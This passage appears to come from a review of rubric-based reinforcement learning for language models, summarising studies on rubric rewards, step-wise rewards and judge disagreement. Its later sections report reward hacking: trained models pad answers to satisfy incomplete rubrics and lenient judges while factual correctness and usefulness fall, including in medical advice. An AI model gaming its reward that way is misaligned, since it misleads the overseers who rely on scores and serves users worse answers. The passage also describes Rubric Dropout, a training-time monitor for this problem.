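Rubric-based training offers more evidence about trained models, but it doesn't fill the gap, because language models usually apply the rubrics and often write them too. No human rater scores the answers during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in four steps:

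1. A stronger model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. GPT-4o mini scores each answer. It either judges the criteria one by one, for a weighted total, or reads them all and gives a single score from 1 to 10.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely.

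The single score worked best. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA result is more convincing because its questions have fixed answers, whereas GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the HealthBench answers.

A smaller experiment shows where the HealthBench gain came from:

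| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The rubric written without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the reference answer alone, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones.

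The rubric score still covers the whole answer, so it has the same problem as an overall rating. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have earned a reward. In solutions with the wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right but would have been penalised.

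A judge model linked each rubric criterion to a step in the answer. Training compared each step's score with the scores for the same step in other attempts, then added the result to the reward for a correct final answer. Compared with whole-answer rubric rewards, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On one benchmark, the share of attempts stuck in repeated self-correction also fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Models had learned this habit because whole-answer rubrics rewarded visible checking even when it didn't improve the answer.

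### Higher scores for worse answers

Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric while their answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the results. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned a related topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but it made the same kinds of mistakes.

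A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three checkers preferred the strong-judge model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including particular content and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding faults, so training rewarded the model much more for adding material than for being accurate.

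*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way developers add up the criteria. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, and the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

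The researchers also edited answers to test how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than an ordinary paraphrase might change it. They then grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in the group and avoided a specified failure. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the untrained model still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria.

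Both of these studies used models as judges, and such judges can disagree widely. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and another preferred it 90.3% of the time. Both judges preferred the trained model for writing and dialogue, so the harm isn't universal.

Developers can watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. The comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that both judges miss or that the rubric omits.

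Results from human judges were more favourable in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which trained a model with detailed reward instructions for each prompt. In a blind comparison, most judges preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The test was small, and the judges weren't experts, so they may have missed factual errors like those Mahmoud and colleagues' checkers reported.
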